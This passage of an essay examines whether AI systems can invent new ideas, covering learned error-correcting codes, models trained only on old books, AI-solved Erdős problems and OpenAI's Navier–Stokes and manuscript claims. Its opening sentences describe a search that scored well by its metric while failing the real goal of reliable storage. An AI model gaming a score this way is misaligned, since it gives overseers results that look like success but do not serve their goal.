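With all three models, following the score alone was worse than having no feedback. A search guided only by the score can't detect this, because it is succeeding by that measure. The researchers found the problem by comparing the score with their actual goal, reliable storage.

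### Finding a code and choosing where to look

Even so, the autoencoder had far more freedom than an optimiser that sets the number of copies and has to treat each bit separately. O'Shea and Hoydis gave their sender the whole four-bit message at once, so each signal could depend on several bits, which makes a block code possible. They never told it to use checks, but they chose the message length, the number of transmissions, the noise and the measure of error. The network found a good code that it had never seen, but people had decided which space of possible codes was worth searching.

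Glukhov could use this distinction to argue that the invention lies in choosing the space. That is easier to defend, but the line between choosing a space and searching within it is not sharp. If a search could also choose the block length, it would have a larger space containing both repetition and Hamming's code. *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution* (Liu and Marquardt, 2026) gives a search some of this freedom. Its language model can change the algebraic structure behind a family of quantum codes, the rule for filling in the details, and the way it searches. The best model did better than every run that used random changes or simple step-by-step improvement.

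People still set the limits of that larger space, including fewer than 600 qubits for storing data and at most 12 qubits per check. One could remove more limits until the space contained every possible computer program, and therefore every code that a program can build. But an unguided search of that space would almost never find a good code. Much of the skill lies in knowing which small part to search, as the hint about 85-bit blocks shows.

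The autoencoder also raises a problem for Glukhov's use of the example. He thinks an inventor first imagines something absent from past data. Training changed the autoencoder's parameters in small steps that each tended to reduce its errors, and nothing in this process represented the finished code in advance. If such a process can arrive at Hamming's code, the code itself is not evidence that whoever produced it imagined it first.

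### What Hamming started with

Hamming also built on existing technology. One Friday in 1947 he left a machine running a long calculation, and on Monday he found that it had stopped early because of an error. The machine used a parity bit, a single check that can reveal an error but not its position. Hamming reasoned that if a machine could detect an error, there should be a way for it to locate the error too. In *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950), Hamming writes that large computing machines led him to the problem, and that telephone exchanges already used self-checking circuits.

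He therefore already had the bits, the errors and the parity check, much as Seddas's programs had their functions. His code recombines these elements by applying the check to three overlapping groups of bits. But he found the problem himself, in a nuisance that other people could have tolerated or solved by rerunning the calculation. By contrast, designers chose the problem for every system in this section.

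Hamming also introduced a new variable, the number of positions in which two codewords differ. This comes close to conceptual novelty, although Hume would point out that counting differences is an old idea. The variable makes it possible to calculate, without sending a message, how many flips a code will correct. Seddas's system ranks its codes by this distance because its designers built the measure in. The autoencoder's codewords ended up the right distance apart even though its training never measured distance. However, only the researchers who examined the codewords could explain why they worked.

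## Flight and relativity: can a model go beyond the beliefs in its data?

Hamming began with an unconfirmed belief that a machine able to detect an error should also be able to locate it. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that new knowledge usually begins with beliefs like this, and that AI systems can't form them because they learn only from what people have already recorded. If Felin and Holweg are right, a language model could recombine everything written up to some date and still never propose what most of those writers thought impossible. In 2026 several researchers began to test this by training models only on old text.

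### Beliefs that run ahead of the evidence

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. The management scholars Felin and Holweg infer that such a model will treat a claim as true if it appears often. They compare the process to translation because the model turns one way of saying something into another. It can write sentences that nobody has written before, but in their view these only restate existing knowledge.

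Felin and Holweg trace the problem to an assumption common in AI and cognitive science, that a rational agent should believe a claim only as strongly as the data support it. They call this data-belief symmetry. In data-belief asymmetry, a person believes something that existing data don't support, or even contradict. Psychologists usually treat this as a bias, and it often is one, but Felin and Holweg think it is also where new knowledge comes from. The belief gives a person a reason to act, and she works out a causal theory of what would have to happen for the belief to come true. She uses the theory to choose experiments, which produce new data.

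They also point out that children hear only about 36.5 million words in their first five years. Language models in early 2024 trained on some 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than 350,000 times as much. Yet children say things that nobody has ever said to them. This suggests that people learn language differently from models, but it doesn't show that models cannot reach new ideas in their own way.

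### How the Wright brothers divided up the problem of flight

In the late nineteenth century, the evidence seemed to count against powered flight. People had tried for centuries and failed, and the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died trying in 1896. The scientist Joseph LeConte noted that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly, and that large birds such as turkeys had trouble taking off. Lord Kelvin said he had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation. In 1903, nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew, Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd, and the New York Times estimated that success would take one million to ten million years.

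Counting failures leads to the same pessimism. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate the chance of success after n failures and no successes, gives 1/(n + 2), so after 98 failed machines the estimate for the next one is 1%. But the rule assumes each attempt is like the last. If most machines crashed because the pilot couldn't control them, those crashes are weak evidence about a machine he can control.

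LeConte's observation about birds was roughly right, but it didn't apply to machines. Lift increases with wing area and with the square of speed. A bird scaled up to twice the length weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so it has to fly about 1.4 times as fast to stay up. The power needed is roughly proportional to weight times speed, so the larger bird needs about eleven times the power, but its muscles are only eight times as heavy. Above some size, muscles can't supply enough power, but an engine that produces more power per pound can lift a heavier flyer.

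Wilbur Wright wrote that he had for some years been "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". According to Felin and Holweg, he and his brother Orville studied why earlier machines had failed and concluded that they had to solve three problems: lift, propulsion and steering.

The Wright brothers began their work on lift with Lilienthal's measurements, which covered one wing shape, and found some of his figures too high. They built a wind tunnel and measured how lift changed with a wing's shape and its angle to the air, which was much cheaper and safer than building each wing at full size. For steering, they watched how birds position their wings when they turn, and designed an aircraft whose wings the pilot could twist to make it roll. Felin and Holweg say little about propulsion, but the brothers treated a propeller as a rotating wing, so their wind-tunnel results helped with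 that too. They chose Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, for their flight trials from several places the US Weather Bureau suggested, because they wanted steady wind, open ground, a soft landing surface and some privacy.

The brothers resemble Marx's architect, since they imagined the flight before the aircraft existed. But they are a weaker example of belief without data, because they requested records of earlier attempts from the Smithsonian Institution and studied them closely. They differed from Kelvin mainly in knowing which evidence was important, and their confidence grew as they learned more. Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they chose a case where the unpopular belief proved correct, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is ahead of its time or a delusion. People who tried to build perpetual motion machines also ignored the experts and experimented for years.

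An agent also doesn't have to believe something to test it. If a wind-tunnel test costs $30 and has a 5% chance of leading to something worth $1,000, it is worth $50 on average, so even someone who thinks it will probably fail should run it. Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by a person's willingness to act on it, which makes this case hard to describe. IMAGINE brought water to lamps without any evidence that lamps can grow, so a machine can act beyond its data. But IMAGINE lacked a theory of why one experiment was more promising than another.

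### Galileo and a language model from 1633

Felin and Holweg imagine a language model trained on everything published by 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. Works by Aristotle, Ptolemy and their followers, who put the earth at the centre, would vastly outnumber those of Copernicus. They conclude that the model would describe Galileo's view as delusional, would be more likely to endorse the popular astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, and would have no way to determine which of the two men was right.

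The claim about Galileo underestimates how much a model's answer depends on context. A language model predicts the next word given the words before it, so the majority view matters less when those words suggest a different kind of text. Suppose 1% of texts about the heavens are Copernican, and that these texts mention the moons of Jupiter 20 times as often as the others. The probability that a passage mentioning the moons is Copernican is then

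(0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.17

If the passage also mentions the phases of Venus, and such mentions are independently 20 times as common in Copernican texts, the probability rises to 80%. The model would then probably continue with a Copernican argument. Galileo's *Dialogue*, published in 1632, would give it good ones to draw on.

Old texts contain causal reasoning as well as conclusions, and a model might learn to apply that reasoning to new subjects. Felin and Holweg think that models only repeat the words people use when they reason. As evidence, they cite experiments in which models did much worse on well-known puzzles after researchers slightly changed the wording. They also cite the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of problems that François Chollet designed so that memorised answers would not help. This part of their case is out of date. In December 2024, a preview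 version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first version of the test, and later models have scored higher. Felin and Holweg did allow that future systems might reason in the ways they describe.

The point about Brahe is harder to answer. A model that argues for Copernicus in one context will argue for astrology in another, and neither argument shows that the model has judged which is correct. Most educated people in 1633 couldn't tell either, but Galileo had an advantage because he had looked through a telescope.

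A model that can make its own observations is better placed to go beyond the beliefs in its data than one that has only text. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes an experiment by Logan Wright's group at Yale, in which the language model Claude controls the shape of laser pulses fired at a rubidium atom and collects the results. It can do about a week of human work in one night. This fits Felin and Holweg's description of an intervention because it produces data that nobody had before. But people built the apparatus and chose what to study. Claude's part is like the Wright brothers' testing of wings in a wind tunnel, but the brothers had also worked out that lift was one of the problems they had to solve.

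### Relativity from the knowledge of 1911

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test much like the Galileo thought experiment. Researchers would train a system on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis expects a system to pass within the next decade, according to *El test de Einstein* (El País, 2026). The column adds that this would be humbling for people, since hardly anyone could do the same.

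Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) had proposed a test of this kind a year earlier in *The Einstein Test*. In a later version with the same title, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI system can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs, of which relativity is one.

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind predicts that language models will fail. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning, which the cook from the opening section can illustrate.

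- Deduction applies a rule to a case. Soup left in the heat spoils, and this soup was in the heat, so it will spoil.
- Induction infers a rule from many cases. Every pot left in the heat has spoiled, so heat spoils soup.
- Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. This soup has spoiled in a cool room, so perhaps something alive is multiplying in it.

Abduction can be easy if the possible explanations are already known, as when a doctor matches symptoms to a disease. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy thinks language models can do this but doubts that they can invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

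Zahavy uses general relativity as his example because so little data suggested it. Newton's theory worked extremely well, and the one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an unseen planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error left to reduce, and the natural way to remove the remainder would have been to add a planet. Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a closed, accelerating elevator who cannot tell acceleration from gravity. Zahavy concludes that AI needs world models that simulate physical experience.

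An experiment on simulated planets supports part of his argument. Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues gave a model the orbits of many planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model came up with a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong. This account comes from *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a report in *Nature*.

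But Newton's theory also conflicted with special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly over any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. Anyone could find this contradiction on paper, without a new measurement or a body that feels acceleration. Simplicity can also motivate a new theory. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with four equations. The equations predicted waves that nobody had detected and that later made radio possible. Asimov Press argues that a system trained only to predict electromagnetic measurements would never have found radio. That seems right, but researchers don't have to reward prediction alone. Mullainathan suggests also judging AI systems by how simple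 their theories are and how much they explain.

A 1911 cutoff is too late for the test. In 1907, Einstein published the idea that acceleration and gravity are equivalent, so a good library from 1911 would already contain it. Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive the rest of the theory from Einstein's assumptions, so a success would be impressive but would not refute him. To test whether a model can come up with the elevator thought experiment, its training data would have to stop before the end of 1907.

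### Models trained on old books

A vintage language model is trained only on text from before a chosen date. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made several for a project he calls Machina Mirabilis. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a larger one in *Introducing talkie*. The figures in the table come from the developers' own pages.

| Model | Last year of text | Parameters | Tokens of training text |
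|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1899 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion |
| GPT-1905 (Hla) | 1904 | 3.29 billion | about 40 billion |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

Hla wanted to see whether a model could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity, so he trained GPT-1900 on more physics texts and then used reinforcement learning. According to his page for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model is given evidence such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay and has to reason about why nineteenth-century physics can't explain it. This version scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, and a later one scored higher. His page for *GPT-1905* says its training text covers Planck's early work but stops just before Einstein's 1905 papers.

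The model's most striking answer was about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. It proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which sounds like Einstein's idea of light quanta. But 张 reports that the model failed most of the time and mainly imitated the language of its sources. Hla had also given it the elevator thought experiment as a prompt for general relativity.

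The answer about pulses is less impressive than it sounds. Newton had already thought that light consists of particles, so the basic idea was available in old books. Einstein added a relation between energy and frequency. An electron leaves the metal with an energy of at most

K = hf − W

where f is the light's frequency, h is Planck's constant and W is the energy needed to escape from the metal. For sodium W is about 2.3 electronvolts. Violet light delivers about 3.1 electronvolts at a time, so its electrons emerge with up to 0.8. Red light delivers only about 1.8, so it releases none, however bright it is. Someone can check these figures in a laboratory. A model that only proposes "pulses" has not yet said anything about colour, which is the puzzling part of the effect.

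Levine and colleagues trained talkie on English-language books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. Hassabis's test wouldn't work on it because people had written a great deal about relativity by 1930. The researchers suggest asking such models for later inventions, such as a helicopter patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. Their reported results are for more basic abilities.

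One test used nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events to measure talkie's surprise, which is higher when the model gives the actual text a lower probability. A probability of 1/2 for the next character means 1 bit of surprise, and 1/4 means 2 bits. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This shows that later events were unfamiliar to the model, but not that it could have predicted any of them.

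In the other test, models trained on pre-1931 text tried to write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. They saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. Their only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best one, talkie was given a program that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a small but clear case of recombination by a model that had never read about a digital computer.

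### Later text that gets in

Levine and colleagues call vintage models "contamination-free by construction", but their own results show that this is hard to achieve. An old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes, and a library may have recorded the wrong date for a modern book. They filtered out documents containing anachronisms, yet an early version of talkie could still list Franklin Roosevelt's laws from the 1930s. The 13-billion-parameter model has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

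Hla had the same problem. He writes on his page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard 22-billion-token model had been trained on some text from after 1900, so he trained another without it. The version that scored 0.58 appears to come from the standard model, which makes its score harder to interpret. Even a small leak can ruin such an experiment, because a single footnote about photons may contain the answer.

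Modern knowledge can also enter a model after its main training. To make talkie better at conversation, Levine and colleagues had one modern language model rate its answers and another chat with it. They acknowledge that this influences talkie's behaviour, and after this training an earlier version spoke in the numbered lists typical of websites. A rating model trained on modern physics could similarly rate answers higher when they resemble modern physics, even if nobody intended it to.

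### What a failure or a success would mean

We can infer little about larger models from these models' failures. GPT-1900 was trained on 22 billion tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the 13 trillion that Felin and Holweg give for models in early 2024. The text was also poor, because computers had transcribed most of it from scanned pages. In one experiment, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Automatically cleaning the text raised this to about 70%.

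We can interpret a failure better by comparing the vintage model with a modern model of the same size. Levine and colleagues built such a twin for talkie, with the same architecture and amount of training computation but text from the web. The two performed similarly on language understanding and arithmetic, but talkie did worse on knowledge. About half of that gap disappeared when the researchers removed questions that made no sense in 1930. If the twin can't work through the mathematics of general relativity even after reading about it, we can't blame the vintage model's failure on its old data.

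Larger vintage models are coming, but there may not be enough old text to settle the question. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in the summer of 2026. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to match the original ChatGPT, which is far behind current models. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) lists another vintage model, TypewriterLM, with 7 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. That cutoff is closer to Hassabis's date of 1911, but a model cut off in 1911 would have less training text than talkie. To match today's best models, it would have to learn much more from each page or from practice at solving problems.

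Success would also be hard to interpret, because Hla's prompts told the model which observations were important and that the physics of its day couldn't explain them. A physicist in 1900 had to pick those observations out of hundreds of small discrepancies, most of which had ordinary causes. The elevator is an even bigger hint, because Einstein's main insight was that it mattered.

Selecting the best answers can also create a false success. Suppose one answer in 500 happens to resemble a real discovery. If the model writes 1,000 answers, there is an 86% chance that at least one will resemble it. A person who knows modern physics will notice that answer at once, but the model may not rank it above the other 999. Felin and Holweg raised this problem using the example of Galileo and Brahe.

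A fair test would therefore include puzzles with ordinary solutions. For example, in 1911 astronomers attributed some unexplained green light from nebulae to an unknown element, nebulium. In 1927 Ira Bowen showed that the light came from oxygen. A model should fail on this puzzle if it explains every anomaly with new physics, and on Mercury's orbit if it always adds a planet. Before the test, the researchers would also have to fix the number of attempts and check that the model can solve ordinary physics problems of the period. The model would then have to choose its own best answer.

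The answer should include numbers. In general relativity, the point where a planet comes closest to the sun moves forward on each orbit by

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)) radians

Here GM/c² is 1.48 kilometres for the sun, a is the average of the planet's greatest and smallest distances from the sun, and e measures how stretched its orbit is. For Mercury, a(1 − e²) is about 55.5 million kilometres, so the shift is 0.104 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits in a century. This matches the known discrepancy without any adjustment. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that the calculation explained a known result, so it carried less weight than a prediction.

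Mercury would be an especially poor test for a machine. The schoolteacher Paul Gerber published the same formula in 1898, based on an argument that physicists later rejected, so the formula could be in a model's training data. The bending of starlight is a better test, because nobody had published the correct value by 1911. General relativity implies that light passing the edge of the sun bends by 4GM/(c²R), or 1.75 arcseconds, where R is the sun's radius. This is twice the Newtonian estimate, and astronomers first confirmed it during an eclipse in 1919.

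Researchers can also test modern models without building a historical library. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. They can therefore use much more capable models, but a model may recognise the disguised discovery. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing models on a recent discovery that they should not know about yet. He would check whether the model starts to ask the right questions, which is closer to what Einstein did than answering a question that someone else has already identified as important. A problem that nobody has solved would be an even stricter test, because no answer can have leaked into the model's training data.

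## Mathematical proofs and an enzyme: new results from AI in 2026

Mathematics has many unsolved problems, and a computer can check a proof even if nobody knew the answer beforehand. AI systems solved several well-known problems in 2026, but the mathematician Terence Tao complained in a lecture that year that little of the evidence came from controlled conditions. Companies announced their successes but not their failures, and they often left out the cost, how much people had helped, and how much of a solution already existed in the literature. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) dealt with most of these complaints by choosing the problems and setting the budget in advance.

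### Sixty-eight open problems

Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists them on a website. In August 2026 he chose 68 unsolved ones that he thought especially difficult and interesting. A person's solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. An AI system had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

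Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, gave each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of 72 hours and $300 of computing. The models had no internet access, but they could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra solved a third problem in the same run, but the researchers didn't count it because Astra had spent $405 on it. They had not known Astra's prices in advance and had let it go over the limit.

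Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved five problems across all its attempts, including the official run.

| Problem | What Astra proved | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Erdős's limit on sets of numbers with distinct sums is wrong | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | if every finite part of a network is close enough to two-colourable, three colours are enough for the whole | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
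| 126 | adding pairs of numbers from a large set always brings in many different prime factors | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | a network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | certain growth rates all occur when one counts how many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Astra tried 56 of the other problems between two and five times each and solved none. It may still be able to solve some of them, because a model that solves a problem in one attempt out of three will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them with a newer OpenAI model.

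### Twelve people in a line

Problem 548 dates from 1962 and is about networks. Suppose 12 people are at a party and some pairs are friends. We want to find five who form a chain, in which the first knows the second, the second knows the third, and so on. A chain is one kind of tree, a pattern that connects all five people without any loops. We could also look for any other tree, such as one person who knows the other four.

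If the party consists of three groups of four, and each person knows only the other three in their group, there are 18 friendships and no five-person tree. Erdős and Sós conjectured that 19 friendships among the 12 people guarantee every five-person tree. In general, they conjectured that more than (k − 2)n/2 friendships among n people guarantee every tree of k people.

Adamczewski and Bloom call Astra's proof "surprisingly short and elegant". For the party, it goes like this:

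1. Line up the 12 people in every possible order, and each time count the friends of the person at the front. Each person is at the front in 11! orders, and each friendship counts once for each friend. With m friendships, the total is therefore 2m × 11!.
2. Choose a tree and decide which place in it the front person should occupy. Call a friend "early" if the people from the front of the line up to that friend do not yet contain such a tree.
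3. Show that all the orders together contain at most 3 × 12! early friends.
4. If the party does not contain the tree at all, every friend is early. Then 2m × 11! is at most 3 × 12!, so m is at most 18. With 19 friendships, the tree must be there.

The third step is easy if the tree is one person who knows four others. When that person is at the front, the fourth friend in the line completes the tree, so only the first three friends are early. For a chain, some orders contain more than three early friends. Astra's proof shows by induction that other orders always have few enough early friends to offset these.

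Orders, friendships and trees are all familiar, and counting the same thing in two ways is a standard method, so this looks like recombination. The number of early friends may be a new quantity, as Hamming's distance between codewords was, but Astra built it from old ones. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a famous problem may need only a small change to existing methods, and that experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. They have not yet worked out how the proof of problem 571, which Bloom considers the hardest of the five, relates to earlier research.

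Mathematicians who examined another of Astra's results found it less novel than it had first appeared. Its key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American, which credits the model with superhuman patience rather than a profound leap. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, nevertheless called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Both descriptions can be right, since the two papers were available to every mathematician in the field but combining them still required seeing how they fitted together.

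### Where Erdős was wrong

In two of the five problems, Astra disproved what Erdős had believed, although Felin and Holweg had expected language models to repeat what most of their sources say.

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Starting at 1 and doubling gives a set of n numbers whose largest is 0.5 × 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets that reduced this to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ, and Erdős conjectured that the fraction could not go below some positive limit. Astra proved that it can go below any positive number, although the proof does not give the size of the set needed.

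The test made it easier to contradict Erdős because a disproof counted as much as a proof. Astra could look for a counterexample without a reason to doubt him, since Epoch AI had already decided the problem was worth $300.

### A vortex that speeds up without limit

OpenAI made a much bigger claim on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that a fluid can do this if a smooth outside force acts on it.

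The solution is a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it speeds up, while its energy stays finite. For example, speed can grow without limit on a finite amount of energy in a series of layers where each moves twice as fast as the one before but fills an eighth of the volume. Energy depends on mass times the square of speed, so each layer has half the energy of the one before, and the total never exceeds twice the energy of the first layer.

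The basic strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians based in Spain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that reaches unlimited speed. Each solution needed only a smooth force, but the combined force could be too irregular for the prize problem. The AI system apparently found a way to keep it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. On this account, the system overcame the last and hardest obstacle in an existing method, an important achievement that probably did not require a new concept.

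People also steered the work. OpenAI's researchers gave groups of agents different versions of the question, telling some to look for a proof and others for a disproof. When the agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it and gave them that solution to build on. They also used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents, running on a model that OpenAI had not released. The agents had a proof after 88 hours.

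### What the system had been told

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same family of problems, partly with OpenAI's models. They announced their results on frictionless fluids 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method.

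OpenAI admits that it started work after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. It considers it unlikely, but "cannot rule out", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It also says that the proofs differ significantly. Even a shared method would not prove copying, because both teams could have got it from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

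A biological discovery led to a similar dispute in the same month. Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported on 23 September. A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

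If those findings reached the model that made the discovery, in its training data or in a prompt, it may only have recalled or extended the group's work. Otherwise, it may have arrived at the same result independently. Anthropic's announcement could look the same either way, so distinguishing the two would require a record of what the group told Claude and when, and of what the model later had access to.

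The dispute also weakens a useful rule from the opening section, that a system cannot have read an idea that is new in history. A search of the published literature can miss an idea that a scientist has typed into a chat window. Epoch AI's test controls for this better than most. The developers' latest stated knowledge cutoff for any tested model is June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems. However, nobody outside a company can check whether its training data included an unpublished partial result.

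### Seven hundred manuscripts and a sign error

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure, which used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing per result. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, so these numbers can't be used to calculate a success rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

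One manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have a real part of exactly 1/2. It contains the model's claimed proof that none has a real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who proved this would get an "instant Fields Medal" (Hindustan Times, *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, 2026).

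The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. Sutherland expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

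If Lean accepts a proof, the statement written in Lean follows from the axioms, unless Lean itself has a bug. People still have to check that this statement is the one mathematicians were interested in. For example, "density" has several definitions, and one Erdős problem was stated without specifying which to use. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, while it remains open under a third.

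A Lean proof can also differ from its accompanying paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. So the theorem is probably true, but a mathematician who studies the paper to learn the method may be reading an argument that no computer has checked.

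Some of the October manuscripts are hard to learn from. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. Until specialists can follow these proofs, they can't say whether any of them contains a new concept. On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more results, but it has withheld the 1,147-page proof of one, about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, while a committee decides what to do with it.

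### Who asks the questions

Erdős or his colleagues posed most of the problems in Epoch AI's test, and Bloom selected them. The Clay Institute chose the Navier–Stokes problem in 2000, and OpenAI's researchers decided to try it. The model behind the October manuscripts also worked on assigned goals. thezvi quotes a prompt instructing it to resolve each problem, even if it was open. In its September 2026 statement *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, but added that "people still set our research priorities".

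Mathematics also takes creativity after the goal is set. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas, the intermediate results on the way to a theorem, is "often much more difficult than proving them". For problem 548, nobody told Astra that the number of early friends might be limited, so it had to come up with that claim before it could prove it. The claim is more general than the conjecture because it also applies to parties that do contain the tree. So Astra formed its own conjecture, but as an instrumental goal, to settle a question from 1962.

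There is a little evidence that a model has gone further and posed its own problems. According to Infobae, several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the October manuscripts. Some were very specific, and others contradicted what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed the problems itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

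Their suspicion is plausible, since 4,000 research problems are a lot for people to collect, but OpenAI could also have taken obscure questions from the ends of published papers. A list of all 4,000 with their sources would settle the matter. Even if the model wrote some of them, OpenAI's researchers may have asked it for new problems and then chosen which answers to publish. To choose its own research, the model would also have to judge which problems deserve the effort. Erdős made such judgements when he offered larger prizes for problems he thought more important or difficult.

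## Language-model agents left to choose their own task

Some mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model had posed some of its own problems, but they couldn't tell because OpenAI had also given it thousands. A language model's choices are easier to see when nobody gives it a task. Researchers study these choices with a language-model agent, a program that runs a language model in a loop. The program carries out the actions the model writes, such as opening a file, and returns the results to the model. People normally start the loop with a task, but since 2025 several researchers have started it without one.

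### A calculator, a password generator and a leap-year checker

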